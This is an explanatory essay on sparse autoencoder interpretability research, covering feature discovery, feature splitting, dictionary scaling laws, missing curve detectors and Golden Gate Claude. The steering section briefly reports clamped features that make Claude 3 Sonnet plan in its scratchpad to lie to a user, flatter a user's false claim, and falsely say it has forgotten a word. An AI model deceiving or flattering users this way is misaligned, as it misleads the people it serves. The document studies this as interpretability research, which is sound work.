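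On the output side, the feature clearly raises the logits of a small, separate group of tokens, made up of Arabic characters and the fragments from which the model assembles them, and leaves most other logits almost unchanged. To confirm that the feature affects the model's predictions, the researchers ablated it, subtracting its contribution from the activations and letting the model continue. In an example passage, every prediction of an Arabic-script token got worse, while the prediction of a full stop improved. Setting the feature to its highest observed value instead made the model continue a list of numbers in Arabic.

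In this example, text in one script both activates the feature and follows it, so a match is fairly easy to get. Other features match in more specific ways. One of the Pythia features is active on apostrophes, and when Cunningham and colleagues ablated it, the logit that fell most was that of "s", as in "let's". In the smallest dictionary of the one-layer model, four features form a loop that produces HTML, the markup language of web pages:

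| Active on | Makes more likely |
|---|---|
| The opening of a tag | Tag names |
| Tag names | The closing of the tag |
| The closing of a tag | Whitespace |
| Whitespace | The opening of a new tag |

For a broader sample, Bricken and colleagues gave descriptions of features to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asked which tokens each feature should make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is less clean than the Arabic one because Claude had seen each feature's ten most favoured tokens when it wrote the description, and the researchers tested it on the next fifty.

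A control experiment showed that features can score well for describable activations even when the model has learned nothing, which is why their effect on the output also matters. The researchers shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. When Claude had to predict activations from descriptions, the features from the shuffled model got a higher median score than those from the real one. Many of them responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and so were trivial to describe. They scored at chance on the output test because the output weights were random.

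The agreement between inputs and outputs is a use-novel result, and it rules out the idea that the features are patterns in the text with no bearing on what the model does. It is weaker evidence that the model computes with these particular units. The MLP is the last component before the output in a one-layer model, and training has already shaped its activations to favour the right next token. If an SAE only averaged the activations over Arabic passages, that average would favour Arabic tokens too. Someone who thought SAEs only pick up clusters of similar text could therefore have expected the ablation result. Comparisons with neurons and with a shuffled model don't settle whether the model computes with these units.

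### One base64 feature becomes three

Base64 writes arbitrary computer data with 64 ordinary characters, producing strings like the one at the end of a YouTube address. The researchers had some reason to expect a feature for it, because in 2022 they had seen a base64 neuron in the models studied in *Softmax Linear Units*, but they did not expect the number of such features to depend on the size of the dictionary.

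| Features in the dictionary | Features for base64 |
|---|---|
| 512 | One, active on every token of a base64 string |
| 4,096 | Three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, one with no obvious rule |
| 16,384 | Many more |

Bricken and colleagues named this pattern feature splitting. The letter and digit features predict nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives other digits much lower scores. This is because two digits in a row would normally form one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. The difference between the two features therefore helps the model predict the next token.

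The first clue to the remaining feature was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg". Base64 turns every three bytes of data into four characters, and three spaces become "ICAg", so this token stands for six spaces. The researchers then decoded the passages that activated each of the three features most strongly. Only the remaining feature's passages contained stretches that decoded into ASCII, the standard code for plain English text.

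A model can detect base64-encoded ASCII text without decoding it. Every ASCII character has a code below 128, so the first bit of its byte is zero. The first character in each group of four base64 characters must therefore be a capital letter or one of the letters a to f, which make up half of the 64 possibilities. This gives encoded text different character frequencies from encoded images or random keys.

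The ASCII feature is a clear unanticipated finding. The researchers presented it as a case where the method surprised them, unlike techniques that search only for what a researcher already has in mind. They inferred the rule from the feature's strongest examples and checked it on the same kind of example, so new text would have been a better test. The comparison with the other two features at least shows that the pattern is not common to all base64.

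The same thing happened in other subjects. The smallest dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which raises the probability of general continuations such as "denominator" and "remainder". The dictionary with 16,384 features has separate features for "the" in texts about machine learning ("dataset", "classifier"), abstract algebra ("quotient", "subgroup"), and gravitation and field theory ("Lagrangian", "spacetime"). Features can also merge from one dictionary to the next, so the splits don't form a strict tree.

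Feature splitting also explained something that had looked like a bug. Small dictionaries contain many features that are active on every occurrence of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These seemed out of place in the MLP because a model can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" by a more direct route. The small dictionary had combined many "P" features into one. In larger dictionaries they appear separately, each active in its own kind of context and with its own effect on the output.

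The separation of merged features fits what Conjecture's researchers had reasoned in 2022, but they had also expected it to end at the right dictionary size. Instead, the SAE still produced new and rarer features when its dictionary was 256 times the number of neurons.

The Pythia experiments had hinted at something similar. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy traded off smoothly against sparsity, and no bend in the curve marked a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break up the activations, though they thought confirming it would take many more experiments. They had also noticed that their apostrophe feature ignored some apostrophes, and that other features covered those in "I'll" and "don't". But they did not follow one feature through dictionaries of increasing size, and the concept of splitting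 comes from the October paper.

Feature splitting alone is weak evidence that a model uses the features, because any method that sorts text into groups will produce finer groups when it is allowed more of them. A librarian with 500 shelf labels might use one for mathematics, and with 16,000 would use separate labels for algebra and topology.

### More than a hundred features for "the"

In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Other common words, such as "a" and "of", and punctuation marks such as the full stop also have separate features for different kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues wrote that such features were "not what we expected to find". They would have thought it more natural for the model to have one feature for "the" and another for physics, and to activate both when "the" occurs in a physics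 text. They call this a compositional code, and they call a code with a separate feature for each combination a local code.

Bricken gives two possible explanations. The model may use a local code, at least in part, or it may use a compositional code that the SAE turns into a local one. The second is a serious possibility because the L1 penalty can be lower for a local code. Suppose the model has perpendicular unit directions for "the" and for physics, and both are present at strength 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. An SAE with one feature halfway between them needs a single activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty is almost 30% lower with the single feature. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* later demonstrated the effect in a toy network.

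Bricken and colleagues nevertheless thought that the model probably used a local code to some extent, because such a code allows sharper predictions. If "the" and physics have separate features, the features' effects on the logits add up. Words that often follow "the" get a boost even when they have nothing to do with physics, and so do physics terms that rarely follow "the". A combined feature can boost just the words that fit both, such as "Lagrangian".

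These features seem less strange when we consider their effect on the output, because the MLP in this model only adjusts the scores of the next token. The feature for "the" in mathematics is also active on words such as "special" and "this" in mathematical text, which a noun phrase can also follow. A better description of it may be "a mathematical noun is coming". This description is plausible, but it is an accommodation because nobody proposed it in advance.

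### From evenly spaced features to clumps

When Anthropic's researchers placed the features of three 2023 dictionaries on a single two-dimensional map, the base64 features of all three formed one tight group, the Arabic features formed another, and many other subjects had groups of their own. This did not match the simple picture of superposition they had taken from *Toy Models*, in which features interfere with each other, so training pushes their directions apart until they are spread out roughly evenly.

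The researchers considered two reasons why related features might have similar directions. The first was that related features are often active together, which the toy networks had already shown can bring directions closer. The second, which they thought was probably more important, was that related features have similar effects. The digit and letter features for base64 favour almost the same next tokens, so they need to affect the neurons in almost the same way. The toy networks could not have shown this because their features only had to be reconstructed.

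They also suggested that some features might be continuous families, which they called feature manifolds, rather than single directions. An SAE can only approximate a continuous range with separate directions, much as a polygon approximates a circle, and a larger dictionary always allows a closer approximation.

The toy results naturally suggested that features would be evenly spaced. This turned out wrong for a real model, and the researchers accommodated the result by adopting pictures that fit it. They said that the experiments had made them more confident in some version of superposition, but the clumps cannot be the reason. They cited the number of interpretable features, output effects that mostly made sense, and what they call interference weights, which are small effects on unrelated tokens that overlapping directions should produce. The Arabic feature has many of them, and its counterpart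 in a second model trained from a different random start shares its effects on Arabic tokens but not its small effects on unrelated ones. Superposition implies such noise, but almost any theory of an imperfectly trained network would too.

### The conjecture of "true features"

To explain splitting, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealized set of features that an SAE would return if its dictionary were unlimited in size. In this account, the model packs related features in the set very close together. A small dictionary would have too few entries to list each one separately, so the SAE would return broader features that roughly cover them.

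They concluded that if the conjecture is right, finding the correct dictionary size matters less than people had thought, since a small dictionary gives a usable summary of a large one. A strange feature should also start to make sense when a larger dictionary splits it or someone looks at it closely enough, as with the ASCII feature.

Further consequences follow that are easier to test:

- **Splitting should end.** Beyond a certain size, additional entries should stay dead or duplicate existing features, as Conjecture's researchers had reasoned in 2022.
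- **Nothing should go missing.** When a broad feature splits, its successors together should be active wherever it was active. The three base64 features passed this check against the one they replaced.
- **Large dictionaries should agree.** If there is one idealized set, SAEs that differ in their random starting point or their penalty should approach it as they grow.

If these consequences were not observed, that would count against the conjecture but not against the wider theory of superposition. Bricken and colleagues noted that some versions of the theory, such as those with feature manifolds, may have no correct number of features. Splitting that eventually stopped would therefore support the idealized set of features, while splitting that continued forever would support manifolds. This flexibility was reasonable when splitting had only just been found, but it means that either outcome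 would give superposition only limited support. Researchers tested the consequences from 2024 onwards, and some of the results fitted neither version.

### Training for sparse activations does not give clean neurons

As an alternative to SAEs, *Toy Models* had proposed building models without superposition, perhaps by training them to keep most neurons inactive. Anthropic's researchers at first thought this would work but would make the models considerably worse at predicting text. They were willing to accept that, because even a poor model would have been valuable for research if each of its neurons represented a single feature.

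Brian Chen ran the experiments, some of which used models where only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons in these models were still polysemantic, even though superposition was impossible because it requires several neurons to represent a feature jointly.

Chen then explained the failure using the example of a single on-off neuron, which does better by firing for two of four equally common inputs than for one. Whether this holds depends on how error is measured. The table covers squared error, which SAEs use, as well as the logarithmic loss used to train language models.

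| The neuron fires for | Logarithmic loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ⅔ = 0.5 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

Under squared error, a guess among three tokens gives the right one a probability of ⅓, for an error of (⅔)² + (⅓)² + (⅓)² = ⅔. A guess between two tokens has an error of (½)² + (½)² = ½. The two arrangements have the same average squared error, but the logarithmic loss penalizes the three-way guess more and so favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that sparse training could not solve this problem for language models. They expected an SAE to avoid it because an SAE minimizes squared error.

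This forecast failed, and the explanation came after the experiments. The researchers reported the failure openly and changed their plans because of it. But their general conclusion went further than the evidence. Based on one method and a model of a single neuron, they stopped believing that any change of architecture could make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic. Cammarata's 2026 estimate that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function doesn't contradict them, because it falls short of 100%, but it does suggest that ordinary training can get much closer to monosemantic neurons than one would expect from the four-token example.

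With that route closed, Anthropic committed to SAEs and made a new forecast. When Bricken and colleagues announced the October results, they wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was, for the first time, "engineering rather than science". They knew the engineering would be hard. A dictionary 100 times as large as a single layer of 10,000 neurons would require an SAE with about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the model itself.

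## Rare concepts, images and missing curve detectors in the larger dictionaries of 2024

That forecast assumed that SAEs would work on large models, which nobody had yet shown. In October 2023 Anthropic's researchers called this one of the most important open questions and wrote that they were quite hopeful, citing the Pythia results and their own preliminary experiments. They also admitted to enormous uncertainty about how much larger a dictionary would have to be for a larger model and how much more data it would need. Templeton and colleagues, who took up the question, thought the method might fail for practical reasons or because large models work in a fundamentally different way. The hope expressed in 2023 was a forecast with a known date, but it was vague because nobody had written down what would count as success.

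### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported on three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and they chose the middle of the model because they expected it to contain abstract features.

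| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A feature counts as dead here if it stays inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

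A third of the features in the 4-million-feature dictionary trained on Sonnet were dead, which was a setback. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had described a new training procedure that left fewer than 1% of features dead, and the team had stopped using special methods to revive them. The team had also trained dictionaries of several million features without trouble.

Another expectation from the April update held up better. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so a researcher with a fixed compute budget can only add features by training for fewer steps. The team had trained many SAEs on a four-layer model to see how the loss depends on both numbers. They expected the general trends to apply to other models, and recommended extrapolating from small runs to plan large ones.

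On Sonnet, the loss fell approximately as a power law of the computing budget *C*:

$$L \approx a\,C^{-b}$$

Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore lowers the loss by the same percentage. The best numbers of features and training steps also followed power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. Templeton and colleagues used these trends to set the length of the largest run and a similar one to choose its learning rate (the size of each training adjustment). The larger dictionaries reached lower losses, as expected.

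This dated forecast came true within a month, but all five researchers behind the April analysis also worked on the Sonnet dictionaries and may already have seen early results. The forecast was also about the loss, which follows power laws even when SAEs are trained on very different data. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports such laws for vectors that represent whole abstracts of scientific papers. For astronomy abstracts, the error was proportional to the number of features raised to the power −0.12, so doubling the dictionary lowered it by about 8%. A smooth curve like this makes budgets easier to plan but is little evidence of whether a language model computes with the features.

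For that reason Templeton and colleagues also looked at the features themselves. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote and tested descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, much as in the 2023 studies, and its descriptions of the features did significantly better. The features also did not simply duplicate neurons, since 82% of those sampled from the smallest dictionary had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3. In this sense, the results justified the hope of 2023.

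On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher outside Anthropic, published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might achieve. The paper appeared sixteen days later, and Casper scored the predictions in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024). The paper achieved three of the ten, including all those given a probability above 50% and none of those below it. Casper nevertheless concluded that it had fallen short, because it scored −0.74 on a scale that adds 1 − *p* for each achievement with predicted probability *p* and subtracts *p* for each failure. That score equals the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities, so the paper fell less than one achievement short of the 3.74 Casper had expected. Casper's more serious complaint was that the paper relied on hand-picked examples and did not show that SAEs could compete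 with other methods at a practical task, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

### OpenAI's extrapolation for GPT-4

In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which describes a dictionary of 16 million features trained on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from an even larger model, GPT-4. They replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest feature activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher can directly choose how many features are active.

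Only 7% of the features in OpenAI's dictionary were dead. Templeton and colleagues had written in May that better training might reduce the number of dead features, and OpenAI's result confirmed this within weeks. Gao and colleagues credit starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, as Anthropic's April procedure also did, and adding a loss term that trains dead features on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct.

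Like Anthropic's team, they tuned the learning rate on small dictionaries and extended the trend to large ones. They also fitted a formula for the error as a function of the number of features *n* and the number active per token *k*. With *k* = 32, it comes to

$$L(n) \approx 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

Here *L* is the squared error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. The formula gives 0.36 for a million features and 0.30 for 16 million, and it levels off at 0.20 as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues had not been sure there should be a floor, but their curves fitted much better with one. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise or some other kind of structure. The floor is an extrapolation that applies only to dictionaries trained in this way. Allowing more active features lowers it slowly.

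The number of tokens needed before the error stopped improving grew roughly as *n* to the power 0.65, where *n* is the number of features in the dictionary. A dictionary 16 times as large would therefore need only about six times as much text, so there would be less than half as much text per feature. The researchers wrote that this trend, too, "must break at some point", because otherwise the data per feature would shrink towards nothing, but they did not say at what size.

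Larger language models were also harder to reconstruct. At the same *k*, a larger model from the GPT-4 family needed a larger dictionary to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. OpenAI said in an accompanying announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, that mapping all the concepts in a leading model might take "billions or trillions of features".

How well the 16-million-feature dictionary reconstructs GPT-4's activations depends on the measure. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations with the reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. On the measure Bricken and colleagues had used for the one-layer model, the share of the improvement in prediction that remains after the replacement, the same dictionary scores 98.2%. The baseline here is GPT-4 with the residual stream removed altogether,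 which ruins its predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well.

A low reconstruction error would not show that the features are meaningful either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate direction for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature, but nobody would learn anything from it. They therefore listed 61 properties of text that a good dictionary might be expected to capture, such as sentiment or language, and looked for the single feature that best tracked each one. In dictionaries for the small model GPT-2, the matches generally improved as the dictionary grew.

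This was closer to a test of prior expectations than browsing a dictionary for striking features, because the researchers had to say what they were looking for. But a larger dictionary offers more candidates for the best match, so selection alone would produce some improvement.

### How common a concept must be to get its own feature

"Billions or trillions" was a loose estimate for all concepts together. Templeton and colleagues had found a more exact way to estimate the dictionary size needed for a particular concept. They first checked how completely their dictionaries covered whole categories of concepts. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then described what each feature responds to, and a human rater judged whether the description singled out the concept.

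Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs. They inferred that the model has many more features than they had found, probably by orders of magnitude, and thought that extracting them all with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had.

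Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often people write about it. To measure this, the researchers took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They preferred single words without other common meanings, and counted them in text similar to the SAEs' training data. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own feature was slightly below one divided by the number of live features:

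$$p_{50} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, this is 1/12,000,000, or one mention in every 12 million tokens. The same calculation for the other dictionaries, and for a much larger one that nobody had trained, gives:

| Live features | Mentions per billion tokens for an even chance |
|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 970 |
| 2.7 million | about 370 |
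| 12 million | about 83 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | about 1 |

A vegetable that appears 500 times per billion tokens would thus probably have its own feature in the two larger dictionaries but not in the smallest. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live features in the dictionary, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

Templeton and colleagues themselves inferred the bottom row, that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens should need a dictionary with about a billion live features. They found the rule after training the dictionaries, so it is not an independent explanation of their results. As a forecast for larger dictionaries, it is unusually precise for this field. But it extrapolates a long way, from three dictionaries whose numbers of live features span a factor of 12 to about 80 times the largest of those numbers.

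Conjecture's researchers had reasoned in 2022 that a dictionary that is too small should learn only the most common features, but nobody had proposed a threshold. Templeton and colleagues suggest a link with Zipf's law, a pattern in which the *n*th most common item in a collection is about 1/*n* times as common as the most common one. If an SAE learns the most common concepts first, a dictionary with *N* live features covers concepts down to the *N*th most common, whose frequency is proportional to 1/*N*. This explains why the threshold is proportional to 1/*N*, but not why it is so close to 1/*N* itself, which depends on how common the most common concept is.

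As with feature splitting, other ways of sorting text could produce the same result by assigning entries to the most common patterns first. Confirming the rule at a billion features would therefore show that SAEs behave predictably as they grow, but it would be only weak evidence that the model uses their features.

A fair test of the billion-feature forecast would also have to count live features over a far larger sample than Templeton and colleagues used. They counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. Suppose a feature activates only on a name that occurs once in 12 million tokens, with mentions scattered at random. It would have a 43% chance of being counted as dead. For a name that occurs once in a billion tokens, the chance would be 99%.

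Existing dictionaries allow easier checks. If the rule is right, the London boroughs without a feature should mostly be the ones people mention least, and OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, with about 15 million live features, should have an even chance of covering a concept that occurs slightly less than once in 15 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on much the same mixture of text as Sonnet, so they could not tell whether a concept must be common in the model's training data or in the SAE's. Training an SAE on text that rarely mentions a concept the model knows well would separate these two possibilities.

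A reconstruction can preserve a concept even if the dictionary has no single feature for it. As Templeton and colleagues note, one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A larger dictionary might therefore have features for the missing boroughs, or Sonnet may represent them as combinations of more general features, and the 60% figure is compatible with both explanations.

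The frequency rule also implies that if an SAE has to encounter a concept a certain number of times to learn it, the amount of training text needed grows in direct proportion to the number of features. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth but expected it to end. Under the frequency rule, proportional growth might replace it.

### Features learned from text respond to images

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text alone, but features they had identified from text were also active when they showed Sonnet matching images. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, responded to photographs of the bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The researchers presented the response to images as an encouraging observation rather than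 a test of a prediction. They mention it in the abstract, and write elsewhere that it "seems like a positive sign" that the method works on inputs so different from its training data.

The finding had a partial precedent in CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, where researchers in 2021 described neurons that respond both to pictures of a person and to the person's written name. Sonnet accepts images as well as text, so someone who knew of those neurons might have guessed that it would also represent a picture of a bridge and the bridge's name in similar ways. It was less obvious that an SAE trained without any pictures would find a direction that represents both.

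The result is use-novel, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that SAEs only pick up clusters of similar text. A photograph of a bridge shares no words with an article about one, so the model must produce similar activations for both. The result is less useful for deciding between SAEs and simpler methods, because with such similar activations, a direction found by averaging the activations on sentences about the bridge might also respond to the picture. The evidence is also limited to examples, mostly of features the researchers chose because they were easy to interpret.

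In a 2025 follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar studied pictures made of text. They had Claude draw smiley faces as ASCII art, which arranges ordinary characters into a drawing, and as SVG, a code that describes a drawing as a list of shapes. They removed any comments that might reveal the subject. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature that responds to mentions of eyes in several languages was also active on the characters and lines of code that represented the eyes. Other Claude models, up to Sonnet 4.5, had similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats.

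A feature might respond to "@" simply because people often use it for an eye. To rule this out, the researchers changed what came before it. An "@" alone did not activate the eye feature, but an "@" after a few characters suggesting the top of a head did. In SVG code, a small circle activated the feature only if the larger circle for the face came first, so moving the eyes to the top of the code removed the activation. In a human artist's drawing of a dog, no nose feature was active until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. The model processes the code from top to bottom, so at the nose's original position it did not yet have enough context to identify the circle.

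These checks make it unlikely that the features respond only to particular symbols. Some responses were understandable mistakes. In another drawing of a dog, generated by a language model, the researchers moved the code for the curves of the mouth away from the code for the eyes. A feature for mouths and lips then became most active on the dog's rounded red collar.

The researchers found the eye feature by examining what was active on the faces, so they had many features to choose from. In a later experiment, they avoided this problem by selecting features from ordinary sentences about things such as smiles and cats. When they used these features to steer the model's drawings, the drawings changed to match. The researchers asked readers to treat all of these results as preliminary, like those a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

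### The missing curve detectors

In the same month as OpenAI's GPT-4 results, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied SAEs to an image model that researchers had already examined neuron by neuron. One of InceptionV1's layers contains a family of ten neurons that detect curves. Each responds most strongly to curves of one orientation and gradually less as the curve rotates away from it. Cammarata and colleagues had mapped these neurons in 2020 by showing the network artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. The map had gaps at orientations to which none of the ten responded strongly.

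Gorton trained an SAE with eight times as many features as neurons on the part of the layer that contains most of the curve detectors, then tested the features on the same kind of artificial curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to curves at several of the missing orientations.

In 2020, researchers came close to predicting this. They pointed out two large gaps and some smaller ones in their map, and partly explained them by noting that the layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which each respond to curves in two quite different orientations and help to cover the gaps. Combined with superposition, this implies that a method that can separate mixed neurons should find ordinary curve detectors at the missing orientations. Anyone could have published that forecast before 2024, including which orientations to look for, but the 2020 researchers did not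 take this step in their account. Finding the new detectors was therefore a use-novel result for SAEs, but it neither confirmed a dated forecast nor came as a complete surprise.

The missing curve detectors are better evidence than a new feature with a plausible name would be. Other researchers had established the pattern from neurons four years earlier, and the SAE's loss contains nothing about curves or orientations, so a feature could have failed to fit the pattern. Still, photographs contain curves at every orientation, and the network responds to curves at the missing orientations through its double-curve neurons. An SAE that only sorted image patches by the activity they cause might also have grouped those curves together. Showing that the network uses the new detectors as units would require tracing what later layers do with them.

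Gorton also looked at one double-curve neuron directly. The SAE represented it mainly with three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE, and tested this by training two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the third feature's highest activation fell while those of the two single-curve features rose. A stronger L1 penalty tends to shrink all activations, so shrinkage can't explain the rise. The rise suggests that the two single curves are the sparser description of the neuron, but not that the rest of the network treats them separately.

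Other neurons also split into separate features. One that responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Another, which researchers could not classify in 2020, turned out to combine features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripes. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and has the impression that these examples are typical of the network, but offers no systematic evidence for this.

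## Steering and Golden Gate Claude

Gorton's experiment left open what a network does with a feature. Researchers can find out by changing the feature's activation while the model runs and watching the output, a method called steering. In May 2024, steering produced the most famous result in SAE research, a version of Claude that turned most conversations towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

### How to clamp a feature

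Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping one feature at a time, which means holding its activation at a value the researcher has chosen. They did this at every token:

1. The model runs normally up to its middle layer and produces an activation vector **x**.
2. The SAE encodes **x** and rebuilds it as **x̂**. The researchers keep the error **e** = **x** − **x̂**, the part of the vector that the SAE failed to capture.
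3. They replace the activation of feature *i* with the chosen value *c* and leave all other activations alone.
4. The decoder builds a new vector from the altered activations, and the researchers add **e** back to it.
5. The remaining layers run on the result.

Everything except feature *i* cancels out, so the whole procedure comes down to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \bigl(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

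We can check this with the three-feature dictionary from the first section. The input (−1.12, 1.66) activates only the HTTP feature, and the reconstruction leaves an error of (0.08, 0.06). If we clamp the citation feature, whose direction is (1, 0), to 5, the decoder returns (3.8, 1.6). Adding the error back gives (3.88, 1.66), which is the original vector plus 5 × (1, 0). Without the error term, some of the change in the model's output might come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

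The formula also shows that clamping uses little of the SAE. Where the feature is inactive, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is zero, so clamping just adds *c***d**ᵢ to the vector. Finding the same direction without an SAE and adding it in the same amount would give exactly the same output.

Templeton and colleagues measured *c* in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data. They usually had to go beyond that maximum to get interesting results, and mostly used values between −10 and 10. They suspected they needed such large values because a feature normally occurs together with several related ones, and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

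### What people expected

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues listed predictable changes in behaviour among the benefits they expected from dictionaries, and they had already steered their one-layer model to produce Arabic text. Their forecast did not specify which behaviours would change or by how much.

Steering also worked without dictionaries. In 2023 Turner and colleagues took the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added it to the activations while the model continued some other text. This shifted the continuation towards the chosen theme. In the same year, Zou and colleagues steered models with directions for concepts such as honesty, extracted from sets of examples. Anyone who knew this work could have expected a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, however obtained, to make a model talk about the bridge. Templeton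 and colleagues acknowledged the earlier work but noted that they had not picked the target behaviours before looking for directions, and that Sonnet was much larger than the models people had usually steered.

Casper's predictions of 5 May 2024 show what an informed critic expected. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on a prediction market, reproduces them in full. Four concern changes to a model's behaviour:

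| Casper's prediction for the next Anthropic paper | Probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning hand-picked, interpretable features up or down while the model runs | 95% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data represented | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new bug that the SAE's training data did not represent | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits that nobody had chosen by looking at the features | 5% | No |

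Casper called the hand-picked experiments "streetlight edits", after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Casper gave a 95% chance that the paper would contain such experiments, since similar ones had already appeared in the literature. To test arbitrary edits, Casper suggested using an SAE to attempt a random sample of the changes that researchers had made with MEMIT, a method for editing a model's weights. Success would have been much better evidence, because nobody could choose the edits to suit the SAE. Casper doubted that this would work well.

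Traders bet on whether at least eight of the ten achievements would happen by 26 May 2025 for a model roughly as good as Sonnet. The market resolved to no.

Since even a critic expected hand-picked steering to appear, its appearance can't do much to separate believers in dictionaries from sceptics.

### What steering did to Sonnet

Clamping the bridge feature to ten times its maximum made the model bring up the bridge, and in one example it began to identify itself as the bridge. Templeton and colleagues reported many other effects, including these:

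| What the feature responds to | Clamped to (multiples of maximum) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | The model mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | It lavishly praises a user who claims to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy | 5 | It plans in its scratchpad to lie to the user |
| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | 2 | It admits that it can't forget a word on request, and reveals the word |
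| Dialogue, especially with assistants | −2 | It drops its assistant persona and answers more like a human |

Most of these effects are fairly predictable from what activates the feature. The dilemma feature is an exception, because someone who knew only that it responds to people in dilemmas would be unlikely to expect the model to confess. The researchers tried it after noticing that it was active just before the model falsely claimed to have forgotten the word.

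"Scaling Monosemanticity" examines a feature for errors in code in more detail. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. Clamping it to a high value on correct code made the model invent an error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on code with a bug made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug.

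Then they added ">>>", the marker for a new line of input in Python, to the end of the faulty code and kept the negative value. The model rewrote the code with the bug fixed. Templeton and colleagues used the word "surprisingly" for this result and warned that it depended on the details of the prompt. The finding was unanticipated, but it is easy to explain afterwards, since a model that no longer treats the code as faulty might continue with a correct version. The same explanation would also have fit if the model had moved on to the next line, so the rewrite adds little support for any precise account of the feature.

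### The bridge that answered questions

A few days after the paper appeared, Anthropic put the steered model online for 24 hours as Golden Gate Claude. It would recommend driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll if a user asked how to spend $10. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. It would probably say it looked like the bridge if asked what it imagined it looked like.

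Anthropic stressed that it had not told the model to play a part or trained it further on new examples, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. The company wrote that its ability to find and alter these features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models work.

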